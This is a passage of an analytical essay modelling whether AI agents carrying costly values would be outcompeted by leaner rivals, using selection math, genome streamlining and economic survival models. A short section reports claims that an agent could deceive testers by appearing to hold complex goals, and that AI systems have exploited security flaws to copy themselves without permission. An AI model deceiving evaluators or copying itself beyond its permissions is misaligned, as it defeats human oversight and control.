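An even split has log-odds of 0, and a 1% share has log-odds of ln(1 ÷ 99), or about −4.6. Going from 50% to 1% therefore takes about 4.6 ÷ s.

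*Drosophila Adaptation to Viral Infection through Defensive Symbiont Evolution* applied this rule to fruit flies under selection by a virus. The flies carried strains of *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that mothers pass to their offspring, and one group of strains declined with an s of about 0.26 per generation. At that rate, a type falls from 50% to 1% in 17 or 18 generations. The favoured group had completely replaced it by generation 20. *Analyzing and Modeling the Spread of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron Lineages BA.1 and BA.2* applied the same calculation to coronavirus variants in France, where 21 days of data were enough to estimate the difference.

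The overhead share, h, is not the same as s. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, criticised biologists for dividing one type's growth rate by the other's, because only the difference shows how fast shares change. If growth is proportional to usable resources and R loses a share h of them, R grows at (1 − h) times L's rate, so:

s = h × r_L

For agents that double once a year, r_L is 0.69, so a 1% overhead gives an s of 0.69% a year. If the agents stop growing and don't take resources from each other, the same overhead gives an s of zero.

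### Free expansion

Suppose L and R start out equal and expand into unclaimed resources. If L grows by a factor X, R grows by X^(1 − h) in the same time, and the ratio of L to R becomes:

X ÷ X^(1 − h) = X^h

The table gives the result for trillion-fold growth (X = 10^12). Its entries and the other worked figures for L and R below are calculated from assumed inputs, not measured from real AI systems.

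| Overhead share h | Ratio of L to R | R's share of the total | Growth L needs before R falls to 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 × 10^-7 (storing R's code) | 1.00002 | 49.9994% | A factor with 2.5 million digits |
| 1% | 1.3 | 43% | About 10^200 |
| 4.8%, or 1/21 (50 tokens on values per 1,000 on the task) | 3.7 | 21% | About 10^42 |

Time doesn't appear in the formula. A trillion-fold expansion takes about 40 doublings, and R ends up with the same share whether they happen once a year or once a week. Faster growth speeds up selection, but it also uses up the room for growth sooner. Expansion into space could add many more factors of ten, but at h = 1% even growth by a factor of 10^40 would leave L only 2.5 times as large as R.

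With a large overhead, such as h = 17%, R would fall to about 1% during the trillion-fold expansion. If R spent 85% of its computation comparing pairs of people, as in the earlier example, L would end up about 16 billion times as large as R.

The formula also assumes that h stays constant. That is reasonable if R expands by making copies of itself, since each copy holds the code, but R could instead grow into one larger agent whose code stays the same length. Its overhead is then a fixed amount k, measured as a fraction of R's starting size, and its size n grows according to:

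dn/dt = r × (n − k)

With a fixed overhead, the ratio of L to R never rises above 1 ÷ (1 − k), however large L becomes. An overhead that starts at 1% and stays fixed leaves R about 1% behind L permanently, while a 1% checking overhead that grows with R keeps widening the gap.

### A full world

Once all resources are claimed, the outcome depends on whether they still change hands. Chevin simulated two types that began by growing 8% and 9% per generation. When both had the same maximum population, s fell towards zero as they approached it. When the faster type also had a higher maximum, it kept displacing the other. For L and R, s could also fall towards zero if each kept the data centres it had already built.

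But computers wear out and contracts end. Suppose all resources come up for renewal at regular intervals, and each agent wins them in proportion to the resources it can use. Every turnover then multiplies R's odds by 1 − h, so s per turnover is very close to h, and the losses accumulate for as long as the competition goes on. This is how long R would take to fall from 50% to 1%:

| Overhead share h | One turnover a year | One a day | One a minute |
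| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 × 10^-7 | 5.7 million years | 16,000 years | 11 years |
| 1% | 460 years | 15 months | 8 hours |
| 4.8% | 94 years | 3 months | 1.6 hours |

If L starts as one agent in a million, each of these times is about four times as long.

Speed matters a great deal here, unlike in free expansion. Hendrycks thinks several generations of AI could pass within minutes, and at one turnover a minute, even the cost of storing R's code would nearly eliminate R in about a decade. But a new generation of software counts as a turnover only if resources change hands. L's developer could produce a thousand new versions in an hour without taking over any buildings from R's owner. Computing time that companies auction by the minute could change hands quickly enough, and is probably the best candidate for such fast selection.

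### When successors don't keep their parents' goals

So far, every successor has inherited its parent's goal. The Price equation, a general rule for how the average of any trait changes, allows for mistakes by adding a second term:

change in average = effect of selection + effect of imperfect inheritance

Let v be the fraction of R's successors that lose their rich values in each generation, and u the fraction of L's successors that acquire them. The change in R's share is then approximately:

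−s × x × (1 − x) + u × (1 − x) − v × x

Starting from an even split, with s = 8 × 10^-7, v = 1% and u = 0, faulty inheritance reduces R's share 25,000 times as fast as selection does. If developers instead give rich values to one in a hundred of L's successors (u = 1%) and v = 0, those values spread to the whole population unless s is greater than 1%. For a developer who wants R's values to last, whether successors keep those values therefore matters much more than how much memory the values take up.

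Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, studied agents that design their own successors while humans decide how much computing each one gets. A successor may have little in common with its parent, so the population's average success need not rise and can even fall towards zero. Harris proved that average success rises to the highest reachable level if success has an upper limit and every agent has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of descendants identical to itself.

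In Harris's model, a program's long-run success depends on how much its line of descendants multiplies per generation, on average, not on how well the program itself does. R could lose ground to L today and still win later by designing better successors. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) similarly distinguishes selection among existing agents from learned improvements that later agents inherit. R could pass on more efficient ways of holding its values, such as a trained habit in place of a slow check, and its overhead would shrink before selection had removed much of it.

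Tolerance of change matters as well. Harris describes a standard biological model in which a type's fitness peaks at one design and falls off on all sides. Its long-run growth factor is:

f_max × (2 ÷ (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

Here f_max is the height of the peak, d is the number of traits that vary, and ν is the squared ratio of the spread of mutations to the width of the peak. Suppose two traits vary and L's peak is half as wide as R's, with ν at 0.04 for L and 0.01 for R. L's peak would then need to be about 10% higher for L to keep level with R. Experiments have confirmed that viruses on a broader, lower peak can outcompete those on a narrower, higher one.

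Nobody knows whether rich or lean goals better tolerate redesign. R might have an advantage because damage to one clause of its code could leave the rest intact, whereas a single error could ruin L's only goal. But R's code is also longer, so it has more places where an error can occur. Harris adds that the model's small, unbiased mutations poorly describe AI systems that redesign themselves.

### Chance

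Luck also changes shares. If five copies of R and five of L bid for ten new contracts, R may win seven despite its overhead. Biologists measure how much luck matters with the effective population size, Ne, the size of an idealised population whose shares would fluctuate by chance as much as the real one's. It is usually smaller than the actual number of individuals, because some leave far more offspring than others or because the population shrank in a bad year.

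A harmful mutation can spread through a whole population by luck when s is smaller than 1/Ne, according to *Longevity and the drift barrier*. For a cost of 8 × 10^-7 per generation, the threshold is an effective population of 1.25 million. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* lists values of about 400 million for the bacterium *E. coli*, 10 million for baker's yeast, 1 million for the fruit fly and 100,000 for the mouse. Selection could detect a cost as small as R's in the bacterium and the yeast, and just about in the fly, but hardly at all in the mouse. (Species really do carry DNA that takes resources to copy, so biologists can test this prediction.)

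The threshold isn't sharp. By a standard formula from the geneticist Motoo Kimura, if R starts with half the population, the chance that it eventually replaces L is:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(Ne × s))

R's chance is 48% when Ne × s is 0.1, 27% when it is 1, and 0.005% when it is 10. The pattern is similar for a type that starts with a single member. According to *Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates*, such a type has a 1/N chance of taking over a population of N if it has no cost. If it has a cost, its chance shrinks exponentially as the population grows.

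For AI systems, it isn't obvious what counts as one competitor. A company may run ten million copies of R, but if it replaces them all on the same afternoon, they are closer to one competitor than to ten million. With 20 independent developers and one round of competition per generation, R's chance would be about 45% at a 1% cost and 28% at 4.8%. The storage cost alone would not visibly change R's chance. If every copy instead competed separately for customers and computing time, Ne could be in the millions. *Wanted*, an article on random variation in organisms, notes that selection can act on smaller differences in larger populations. Selection could still be slow, though. R's storage cost would take almost 6 million turnovers to reduce R's share to 1%.

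Noisy growth hides small costs in much the same way when two firms compete. Suppose the firms that own L and R start at the same size, and let σ be the standard deviation of the yearly difference between their growth rates. After t years, L's expected lead (in logarithms) is s × t, while luck has typically moved the gap by σ × √t. The two are equal when:

t = (σ ÷ s)²

If both firms grow at about 30% a year and R's overhead is 1%, then s is 0.3%. With σ at 20%, the gap takes about 4,400 years to become as large as the noise, and even then R's firm would be ahead about one time in six. The gap would take about 200 years to reach that size if the overhead were 4.8%, and about 690 billion years if the overhead were only the cost of storing R's code.

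These waiting times are for a single pair of firms. Averaging over many independent pairs cancels out much of the luck, so with 100 pairs the wait at a 1% overhead falls from 4,400 years to 44. Averaging helps less if bad luck hits every R at once, such as when a court rules against a clause they all share. Lasting differences in productivity between firms would make the gap even harder to detect.

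### Winner-take-all contests

In some contests the winner gets everything, however close the result. Suppose L and R work on the same project, which takes L a year, and the first to finish gets the whole market. R has an overhead of 8 × 10^-7, so it finishes 25 seconds after L. If nothing else affects the result, R loses the whole market because of an overhead that would otherwise take millions of years to matter.

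Luck affects when real projects finish. If it typically moves the gap between the two finishing times by a month, a 25-second delay to R raises L's chance of winning from 50% to 50.0004%. A 1% overhead delays R by almost four days and gives L a 55% chance, while a 4.8% overhead delays R by 18 days and gives L a 73% chance. A winner-take-all prize makes losing far worse without making a tiny handicap much more likely to decide who loses.

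Accelerating growth can also turn a tiny lead into an enormous one. Suppose that whenever an agent doubles in size, its growth rate doubles too. This might happen if larger agents were much better at improving themselves:

dn/dt = n² for L, and (1 − h) × n² for R

If h is 8 × 10^-7, R has grown only 1.25 million-fold by the time L has grown a trillion-fold. L is then 800,000 times as large as R, whereas under ordinary exponential growth it would be 0.002% larger. Nearly all of this difference appears at the end. When L has grown a thousandfold, it is still less than 0.1% larger than R.

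The same process magnifies every other difference between the two agents. If R had started just one part in a million larger than L, R would have pulled further and further ahead instead. The winner would probably depend on who started first, had more money or found a better algorithm, since any of these could easily matter more than the storage a code of values takes up.

Winner-take-all contests are plausible when a leader can shut out its rivals before they copy it or catch up, for example by controlling a scarce resource or improving itself much faster than they can. Hendrycks thinks that scenarios in which one AI suddenly controls the world usually assume an almost overnight rise in ability, with few other capable agents already around. He expects many useful agents to spread gradually instead. Gradual spread gives R time to recover from a small early loss, but it also gives selection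 longer to work.

### What would stop selection

A single agent that controlled all the resources would have no rivals, so it could keep complex values indefinitely, almost regardless of their cost. Selection might still continue among its copies if they could change and compete for computing time.

Exact copying stops new variants from arising. DNA copying initially gets about one letter in 100,000 wrong, according to Boudry and Friederich, but proofreading and repair reduce that to at most about one in 10 billion in cells such as ours. If R copied its code as a text file with that error rate per bit, about one copy in 6,000 would contain a mistake. Storing the file three times and taking a majority vote on every bit would reduce that to about one copy in 20 trillion, and the three files together would take up only 2.4 millionths of R's memory.

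Error correction protects R from losing its values by accident, but if L already existed, it would still have its advantage. Error correction also works only while R copies itself unchanged. R will have to learn and build better successors to keep up with its rivals, and correcting errors in an old file doesn't show whether a new network still acts on the values recorded there.

Rules can also stop selection by removing the advantage of lacking the values. If inspectors found and shut down 1% of lean agents in each turnover, they would offset an overhead of about 1%. Catching fewer than one in a million would be enough to offset the storage cost alone. They would have to catch far more if L also made money from harms that R refused to commit, because the rule would then have to offset R's restraint cost as well.

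In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want AI reproduction to remain under "absolute and complete" centralised human control. Boudry and Friederich compare human control to domestication, in which breeders choose traits such as docility. If developers and customers did the same with AI, a competitive market would not have to favour selfish agents.

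In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues argue that breeding can go wrong even under human control, because people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. An agent that deceived its testers could keep a simple goal while appearing to have a complex one. They also cite reports of AI systems exploiting security flaws to copy themselves without permission. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call for measurable thresholds that regulators could use to decide when a system can evolve enough to need controls. One natural measure would be how often successors keep their parents' goals.

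Finally, an overhead that every competitor bears puts none of them at a disadvantage. If every café in town follows the same animal-welfare code, none of them loses customers to the others by following it. R's values would be safe in the same way as long as every rival had them too. By Kimura's formula, a lone newcomer with a small advantage s survives early bad luck and takes over a large population with a probability of about 2s. With a 1% advantage, about one in fifty such newcomers would succeed. If the newcomer's only advantage were not needing the memory R uses for its code, the chance would be about one in 600,000. But L would depend much less on luck if a company launched it with a billion dollars and a million copies.

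## What shrinking genomes show

Whenever a cell divides, it copies all its DNA, including any stretches that do nothing for it. Cells have done this for billions of years, in populations of very different sizes, so their genomes are a good place to look for the effect the overhead argument predicts. If competition removes whatever burdens an organism more than it helps, the organisms under the strongest selection should have lost the DNA they don't need. Biologists call this loss genome streamlining.

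### An ocean bacterium with little to spare

*Pelagibacter ubique* is a free-living bacterium from the SAR11 group, which makes up about a quarter of all microbial cells in the ocean. Its genome has 1,308,759 letters, the smallest known for any free-living microorganism when Giovannoni, Short and colleagues (2005) described it. Free-living bacteria usually have 3 to 6 million, according to *Trophic Specialization Results in Genomic Reduction in Free-Living Marine Idiomarina Bacteria*. At 2 bits per letter, the *Pelagibacter* genome would fit into 327 kilobytes, only 1.6 times the size of R's code of values.

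The *Pelagibacter* genome contains 1,354 genes, as Scientific American's *Lean Gene Machine* reported. Giovannoni and colleagues found no disabled remnants of old genes and no transposons, which are stretches of DNA that copy themselves around a genome. The gaps between genes were the shortest yet seen in any cell. But unlike parasites with small genomes, *Pelagibacter* can still make all 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and it has kept the genes it needs to live independently.

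Much of the open ocean is poor in nutrients, so a cell that needs less material to reproduce has an advantage there. According to *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes*, the usual explanation is that a deletion saving a little material and energy makes the cell slightly fitter, and the shorter genome spreads because chance rarely overrides even a slight advantage in a very large population. *Strong Genome-Wide Selection Early in the Evolution of Prochlorococcus* gives a similar account of another abundant ocean microbe, which lost many genes that each had a small effect.

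### Copying a gene and using it

Cells power most of their work with ATP, a molecule that releases energy when split, so biologists can express the energy a gene requires as a number of ATP molecules. Lynch and Marinov (2015) did this for a range of species in *The bioenergetic costs of a gene*. *The Costs of Cellular Features* (2022), a textbook chapter that draws heavily on their work, divides this energy use into three parts. The cell copies the gene's DNA once per division, which takes about 100 ATP molecules per letter in a bacterium. It transcribes the gene, making short-lived copies in RNA. It then translates the RNA into protein, often producing thousands of protein molecules from one gene.

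| Cost of an average gene, in ATP | *E. coli* (a bacterium) | Baker's yeast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying the DNA | 10^5 | 6 × 10^5 |
| Transcribing it into RNA | A few times 10^5 | 1.6 × 10^6 |
| Making the protein | 3 × 10^7 | 8 × 10^8 |
| Building the whole cell | 3 × 10^10 | 3 × 10^12 |
| Copying, as a share of the whole | 0.0003% | 0.00002% |
| Protein, as a share of the whole | 0.1% | 0.03% |

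Copying DNA corresponds to storage in R. Making RNA and protein is closer to checking, since the cell does it to use the gene. In *E. coli*, making the protein takes about 300 times as much energy as copying the gene, and in yeast it takes over 1,000 times as much. R likewise needs far less for storage, which takes less than a millionth of its memory, than for checking, which takes up to 5% of its running time.

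In a human cell, copying a typical gene takes about 4 × 10^7 ATP and transcribing it about 5 × 10^7. The two figures are close because human genes are very long, with large introns that the cell transcribes and then cuts out.

Biologists disagree about some of these numbers. *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose* (2026) argues that *E. coli* uses only 0.28 ATP to make an average amino acid from glucose, while Lynch's recent work puts the figure at 30. Most of the 30 is energy that the cell could have obtained by burning the raw materials instead. Protein is still the main use of energy in both accounts. The 2026 paper attributes 55% of the cell's ATP to linking amino acids into proteins, at 4 ATP per link. By that count, the protein from an average gene takes about 2.7 million of the cell's 5.8 billion ATP, or 0.05% instead of 0.1%.

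Keeping a gene therefore takes a cell very little energy if the gene is rarely used. Copying DNA takes about 2% of a growing microbe's energy, according to *Energetics and genetics across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide*. Ten times as much DNA would raise the cell's energy needs by about 20%, but ten times as many active genes would raise them nearly tenfold. *E. coli* normally makes the proteins for digesting lactose only when lactose is present. R does much the same if it stores its whole code but consults each clause only when a decision requires it.

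Kushwaha, Liebermeister and colleagues (2026), in *Benefit and cost of a protein*, suggest defining a protein's cost by how much making it slows the cell's growth. Schavemaker and Lynch (2025), in *Bioenergetics and the Evolution of Cellular Traits*, describe such an experiment, in which researchers made *E. coli* produce its lactose proteins without any lactose to digest. The loss of growth was more than proportional to the amount of protein. Schavemaker and Lynch suspect that the surplus proteins also interfered with the cell by reacting with the wrong molecules or occupying the helper proteins that fold other proteins. R's values could similarly put it at a greater disadvantage than their use of computation alone would, if they interfere with its other abilities, as some safety training does. The formula s = h × r_L would then underestimate selection against R.

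*E. coli* also seems to waste a surprising amount of its protein production. *A Comparison of the Costs and Benefits of Bacterial Gene Expression* examined most of its proteins while it grew on glucose in a simple medium. Genes with no detectable benefit accounted for 31% of protein production, or about 22% after a correction for genes that can substitute for one another. Both figures are several times R's 5%. Some of these proteins presumably become useful when the glucose runs out or the temperature changes, so a strain without them might outcompete the others in the flask but do worse elsewhere.

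### Why animals and plants keep so much DNA

Most bacterial genomes are 1 to 10 million letters long, and typically less than 5% of the genome lies between genes. Animal and land plant genomes are 100 million to 10 billion letters long, and often less than 5% of the genome codes for protein. *The Costs of Cellular Features* explains the difference mainly by population size. Selection can't reliably remove a burden that reduces fitness by less than about 1/Ne, where Ne is the effective population size, and larger organisms tend to have smaller effective populations.

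Their cells are also larger, so the same stretch of DNA uses a smaller share of the cell's energy. Lynch and Marinov found that a gene's relative burden generally shrinks as cells grow, whether the burden comes from copying the DNA, transcribing it or making protein. The energy share converts into a selection coefficient in the same way as for agents that double once per unit of time.

The table below uses the chapter's costs per letter and round figures for Ne. Its last two columns are rough calculations.

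| | Ne | Energy share per letter | Shortest useless DNA that selection can remove | Useless DNA with the same overhead share as R's code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bacterium | 10^8 | 3 × 10^-9 | About 10 letters | 250 letters |
| Yeast | 10^7 | 10^-10 | 1,000 letters | 8,000 letters |
| Insect or worm | 10^6 | 10^-11 | 100,000 letters | 80,000 letters |
| Human | 10^4 | 10^-11 | 10 million letters | 80,000 letters |

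There is some evidence that selection acts on very small energy savings. Making an amino acid takes between 12 and 71 ATP, depending on which one it is. Replacing the one that takes the most with the one that takes the least, at a single position in a protein, saves *E. coli* at most about 2 × 10^-5 of its energy, even if the cell makes that protein in large quantities. In most proteins it saves much less. Yet in *E. coli* and another bacterium, the average energy needed to make an amino acid is nearly 10% lower in the proteins the cell makes most of than in those it makes least of. In baker's yeast the difference is only 1%, as one would expect if selection is weaker there, but in the flour beetle it is 3%, which fits that explanation less neatly.

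*Energetics and genetics* takes a different view of how complex cells arose. It argues that bacteria evolving toward greater complexity would run short of energy, so they needed an extra supply before they could have many more genes. On this view the supply came from mitochondria, which produce most of a complex cell's ATP. Lynch and Marinov disagree because their figures show no jump in the burden of a gene that cells would have needed mitochondria to offset. The disagreement matters less here than in biology, since on either account an organism with a large energy budget can carry genes that would seriously burden one with a smaller budget.

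Both effects could occur among AI systems if only a few companies can afford to build the largest models. Selection would then threaten R's values least in the most powerful agents, provided that checking those values also took fewer resources or that so few agents competed that luck mattered more.

### Genomes that shrank in the laboratory

In the 1960s the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put the RNA of a virus called Qβ in a test tube with the enzyme that copies it and the raw materials for making RNA. They let the enzyme copy the RNA for a while, moved a little of the mixture to a fresh tube, and repeated this 74 times. By the end, the RNA had lost all three of its original genes but kept the sequence that the enzyme recognises, according to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*.

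Shorter molecules outcompeted longer ones because the enzyme finished copying them sooner. *Protein engineering* reports that the shortened RNA multiplied 15 times as fast as its ancestor. Reviews give different figures for how much it shrank. *In vivo, in vitro and in silico* describes a fall from 3,300 letters to 470 (86%), while *Viruses and Evolution* describes one from 4,217 to 218 (95%).

The experiment is probably the most vivid case of competition stripping something down, but its conditions were extreme. Success depended almost entirely on copying, and around nine-tenths of the RNA was dispensable, an overhead about a million times that of storing R. The researchers supplied the copying enzyme, and the RNA never had to infect a cell, so it did not need the genes for the virus's protein coat. When Spiegelman's group added ethidium bromide, a chemical that partly blocks copying, the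 RNA acquired three mutations within 25 transfers and became more resistant. Selection favoured whatever multiplied fastest in the tube, which without the chemical happened to be a very short molecule.

Researchers have also shortened a bacterium's genome on purpose. *Trimming the genomic fat* describes how a team tried to design a minimal version of *Mycoplasma mycoides* from what biologists already knew about its genes. The first design didn't produce a living cell. The team then disrupted genes throughout the genome to see which ones mattered, and found many that the cell could survive without but needed to grow well. It kept those genes, along with at least one gene from any pair in which either can make up for the loss of the other. The final cell had about half as much DNA as the original, and its population took about 180 minutes to double instead of 60.

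Moger-Reischer, Glass and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of a minimal cell*, tested whether a minimal cell could regain the fitness it lost with its genes. Their minimal strain had 493 genes to its parent's 901 and was 53% less fit in direct competition. They then grew four populations of each strain for 300 days, about 2,000 generations, moving 1% of each culture to fresh medium every day. By the end, the minimal populations' average fitness was 0.998 times that of the original parent.

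The minimal cell had reached its parent strain's starting fitness, but the parent had improved too. Moger-Reischer and colleagues report that the minimal cell adapted 39% faster. If that figure compares total fitness gains, the parent reached about 1.38 times its starting fitness, and the minimal cell was still about 28% behind.

The minimal cell no longer had to copy and run 408 genes, but it lost half its fitness because many of those genes were useful. This suggests that a stripped-down agent may not do better straight away. Removing R's values might damage it similarly if its abilities have come to depend on them. But the cell regained most of its lost fitness through new mutations, so such dependence may only delay the success of a leaner rival.

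The parent strain carried about 400 genes that the minimal cell could live without, and 2,000 generations of competition removed few of them. Moger-Reischer and colleagues found 11 deletions, ten of them in non-essential parts of the genome. The three largest removed about 10,000 letters in total, or 1% of the genome. Selection may have needed more time. If a spare gene used 0.1% of the cell's energy, as an average gene does in *E. coli*, the descendants of a single mutant without it would need more than 20,000 generations to make up half of a population of 20 million.

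### Other routes to a small genome

Some genomes shrink for reasons other than saving resources. If copying mistakes delete DNA more often than they add it, a genome will gradually get shorter wherever selection is too weak to preserve what would be lost. Faulty inheritance could remove R's values in the same way.

Chance is the main explanation for the small genomes of many parasites and of the bacteria that live inside insects. *Strong Genome-Wide Selection* describes how a bacterium that moves into a host no longer needs many of its genes, because the host shelters it. It also tends to have a small effective population, so slightly harmful mutations can spread by chance. *Implications of streamlining theory for microbial ecology* (Giovannoni, Thrash and Temperton, 2014) contrasts this account with the one for free-living bacteria. A parasite's small genome can therefore result from weak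 selection, while *Pelagibacter*'s probably results from strong selection. Counting both as evidence that selection favors simplicity would overstate the support for the overhead argument.

Even in free-living bacteria, small genomes may have causes other than streamlining. *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes* mentions the loss of DNA repair genes and selection for strains that mutate quickly. A shortage of nutrients isn't always necessary either. *Streamlined and Abundant Bacterioplankton Thrive in Functional Cohorts* reports that bacteria with small genomes also dominate Lake Erken, which has a moderate and rising supply of nutrients.

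A cell may also lose a gene because its neighbours supply what the gene helps make. Some functions are "leaky", meaning their products escape and benefit nearby cells. A cell that stops making such a product can save resources as long as other cells keep making it. Biologists call this the Black Queen hypothesis, after the queen of spades in the card game Hearts, which every player tries to avoid holding. *Less Is More* reviews evidence that such gene loss leads to cooperation, with microbes feeding one another. *Pelagibacter* may depend on its neighbours a little, because it can't make a few of the cofactors (small helper molecules) that its enzymes need.

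Here selection does favour the smaller genome, but other members of the community still perform the function. Similarly, the café could throw away its binder if the local market inspected every farm before letting it sell anything, and L might need no rules about fraud where banks and courts reliably catch it. L would then be simple partly because other people and institutions were applying the complicated rules, and it could be in trouble if they stopped.

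### From genes to goals

Complexity can survive very strong competition if it is useful enough. Schavemaker and Lynch cite a survey of 200 species of bacteria and single-celled organisms with flagella, the whip-like tails that cells use for swimming. In most of them, building the flagella took between 0.1% and 40% of the resources the cell used to build itself. Giovannoni and his co-authors acknowledge that many successful bacteria are large cells with complex genomes, and conclude that the minimum complexity a cell needs depends on how it lives. *Eutrophication shifts microbial communities and life-history strategies in the Yangtze River Estuary* describes bacteria with large and small genomes sharing the nutrient-poor water of the East China Sea, where some of those with larger genomes live on drifting particles or exploit occasional bursts of food.

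These cases count against the idea that competition favours simplicity for its own sake. They give much less reason to think R's values would survive, because R holds those values as ends, whereas genes are a means to reproduction. A flagellum survives if it helps the cell reproduce, and R's honesty could survive in the same way if it brought in customers. But R is supposed to keep its promises even when doing so brings in nothing, and a clause that never brings in business is like useless DNA. The comparison suggests that the profitable parts of R's code would last longest under competition.

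In the minimal-cell experiment, mutation would have changed every letter of the genome more than 250 times over the 2,000 generations, which gave selection an enormous supply of variants. R has an advantage that no cell has, because error correction would leave almost no variants of its code, and so almost nothing for selection to act on until somebody builds L. But a developer can remove the entire code in one step, including combinations of clauses that would take ages to lose one at a time, the way a bacterium loses genes.

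Memory is also less scarce for R than DNA is for *Pelagibacter*. A cell has to copy its DNA each time it divides, using material it could have used for something else. A network takes up the same amount of memory whatever its parameters hold, so R's storage needs are a disadvantage only when the network is full or a developer could save money by making it smaller. An agent that had to fit on a cheap phone would be more like *Pelagibacter*.

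A shortage of one resource can also matter more than the total available. *Effect of cellular nutrient economy on the evolution of genome size* measures the nitrogen and phosphorus that DNA requires, as well as the energy, because a cell may run out of those nutrients first. An AI agent with spare memory and customers waiting for answers would be short of running time, so only the time spent on checking would matter much.

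Genomes show what selection can do over a very long time. Selection needs millions of generations to remove a burden as small as R's storage. Microbes have had many times that number, but it is hard to imagine AI systems competing under stable conditions for even millions of generations. Checking is a more serious burden. A check that always adds 1% to R's computation is proportionally ten times the burden that the protein from an average gene places on *E. coli*. If such a check never brought any benefit, a large population of competing agents would probably lose it eventually, unless they learned to switch it off when it wasn't needed, as *E. coli* does with its lactose genes.

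## What markets show about firms with costly aims

The owner of a firm, unlike a bacterium with a useless gene, can decide to earn less for the sake of something else. That owner is in much the same position as R. Economists have argued since the 1950s about how long an owner can do this under competition, and they can check their answers against records of real firms.

### The claim that only profit maximisers last

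Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that firms survive if they make profits and disappear if they make losses, whether the profits come from calculation, habit or luck. In 1953 Milton Friedman used a similar idea to defend economists' usual assumption that firms maximise profits. He argued that few managers solve the textbook equations, but a firm that happens to act as if its managers had solved them will gain resources, and other firms will tend to lose them.

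Alchian's own claim was weaker, as Blume and Easley (2007) explain in *Market Competition and Selection*. A firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, just as someone can win a race in which nobody runs fast. Stephen Enke replied in 1951 that where firms compete actively, only those that come close to maximizing profit will earn enough to stay in business.

In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), Gary Becker applied this kind of reasoning to employers who dislike hiring some group of people. Suppose two groups of workers are equally productive, but one earns £30,000 a year and the other £27,000 because many employers avoid the second group. In Becker's model, a prejudiced employer acts as if the second group's wage were higher than it is:

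perceived wage = actual wage × (1 + d)

If d is 0.2, a prejudiced employer treats a worker who costs £27,000 as if they cost £32,400. The employer therefore hires someone else for £30,000 and gives up £3,000 of profit. Employers without the prejudice save that £3,000 on every worker, so they can charge less and expand. As they expand, they bid up the lower wage until the gap closes or the prejudiced employers have left the market.

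This works only if unprejudiced employers can enter the market or grow without their own costs rising much. Lower profit alone also doesn't force the prejudiced employer out. Someone who earns £100,000 a year instead of £130,000 isn't making a loss and may carry on until retirement, in effect paying for the prejudice out of personal income. Kenneth Arrow later objected that Becker's theory was meant to explain discrimination but predicted that it would disappear.

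Becker's employer has almost no overhead, because the rule "don't hire them" is simple to store and easy to check. Almost all of the £3,000 is therefore a restraint cost.

### How maximising profit can ruin a firm

Friedman's argument has a gap even where competition is fierce, because earnings are uncertain. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, modelled a firm whose capital rises with its earnings and falls with payments to its owners. The firm goes bankrupt when its capital reaches zero. They define profit as the expected value of all future payments to the owners, with later payments discounted.

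Money kept in the firm protects it against a run of losses, but each extra pound adds less protection and earns less than the one before. Above some level of capital, which Dutta and Radner call b\*, a pound is worth more to the owners if it is paid out. A profit-maximising firm therefore pays out everything above b\*, so its capital never exceeds that level. Each time its capital reaches b\*, there is some chance that losses will wipe it out before it returns there. Because this chance recurs, the firm is certain to go bankrupt eventually, and the average time until it does is finite.

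A firm that pays its owners less than it could may last for ever. If it earns m a year on average, with a variance of s, and pays out a steady w that is smaller than m, then with starting capital y its chance of never going bankrupt is:

1 − e^(−2(m − w)y ÷ s)

Suppose R's firm has £5 million in capital and £10 million in yearly revenue. It earns £1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of £2 million, and pays its owners £500,000. If its overhead reduces revenue by the same percentage and leaves other expenses unchanged, the formula gives:

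| R's overhead share | Yearly loss | Chance of never going bankrupt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | £0 | 71% |
| 8 × 10^-7 (storing R's code) | £8 | 71% |
| 1% | £100,000 | 63% |
| 4.8% | £480,000 | 5% |

Storing the values makes no visible difference, but a 4.8% overhead takes nearly half the profit of a firm with a 10% margin. R's firm could get back to 71% by cutting the owners' payments to £20,000 a year. A profit-maximising L, which has no overhead, would still have no chance of lasting for ever.

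Dutta and Radner found that firms that pay their owners so little can still raise money, as long as potential returns vary enough between firms. If a firm could return £1.50 in present value for each pound invested, and investors can get £1.20 elsewhere, the entrepreneur can spend up to 30p on something other than profit. If investors could get £1.50 everywhere, only profit maximisers would find funding.

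The proof also depends on diminishing returns as a firm grows, no risk-free way to earn money, and no rescue for a firm that runs out of capital. Takeovers might also change the result. The firms that last are cautious, but they need not be good. The policy with the best chance of survival never pays the owners anything, so a firm that hoards its money out of greed would do as well in this model as one that keeps it for good ends.

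In a model Nelson and Winter built in the 1980s, profit maximisers grow fastest and take over, but prices are fixed. When prices depend on which firms hold the capital, a different firm can become the most profitable as the firms grow. Blume and Easley showed in 2002 that the market may then never settle down, and that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

Schaffer argues in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that firms with market power can also gain from spite. Suppose a large firm gives up £1 million by cutting its prices too far, and this costs its profit-maximising rival £3 million. The first firm is now less likely to survive than before, but more likely to survive than its rival. With only a few AI developers in the market, an L that behaves like this might threaten R more than one that only saves a little computation.

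### Which tastes matter among investors

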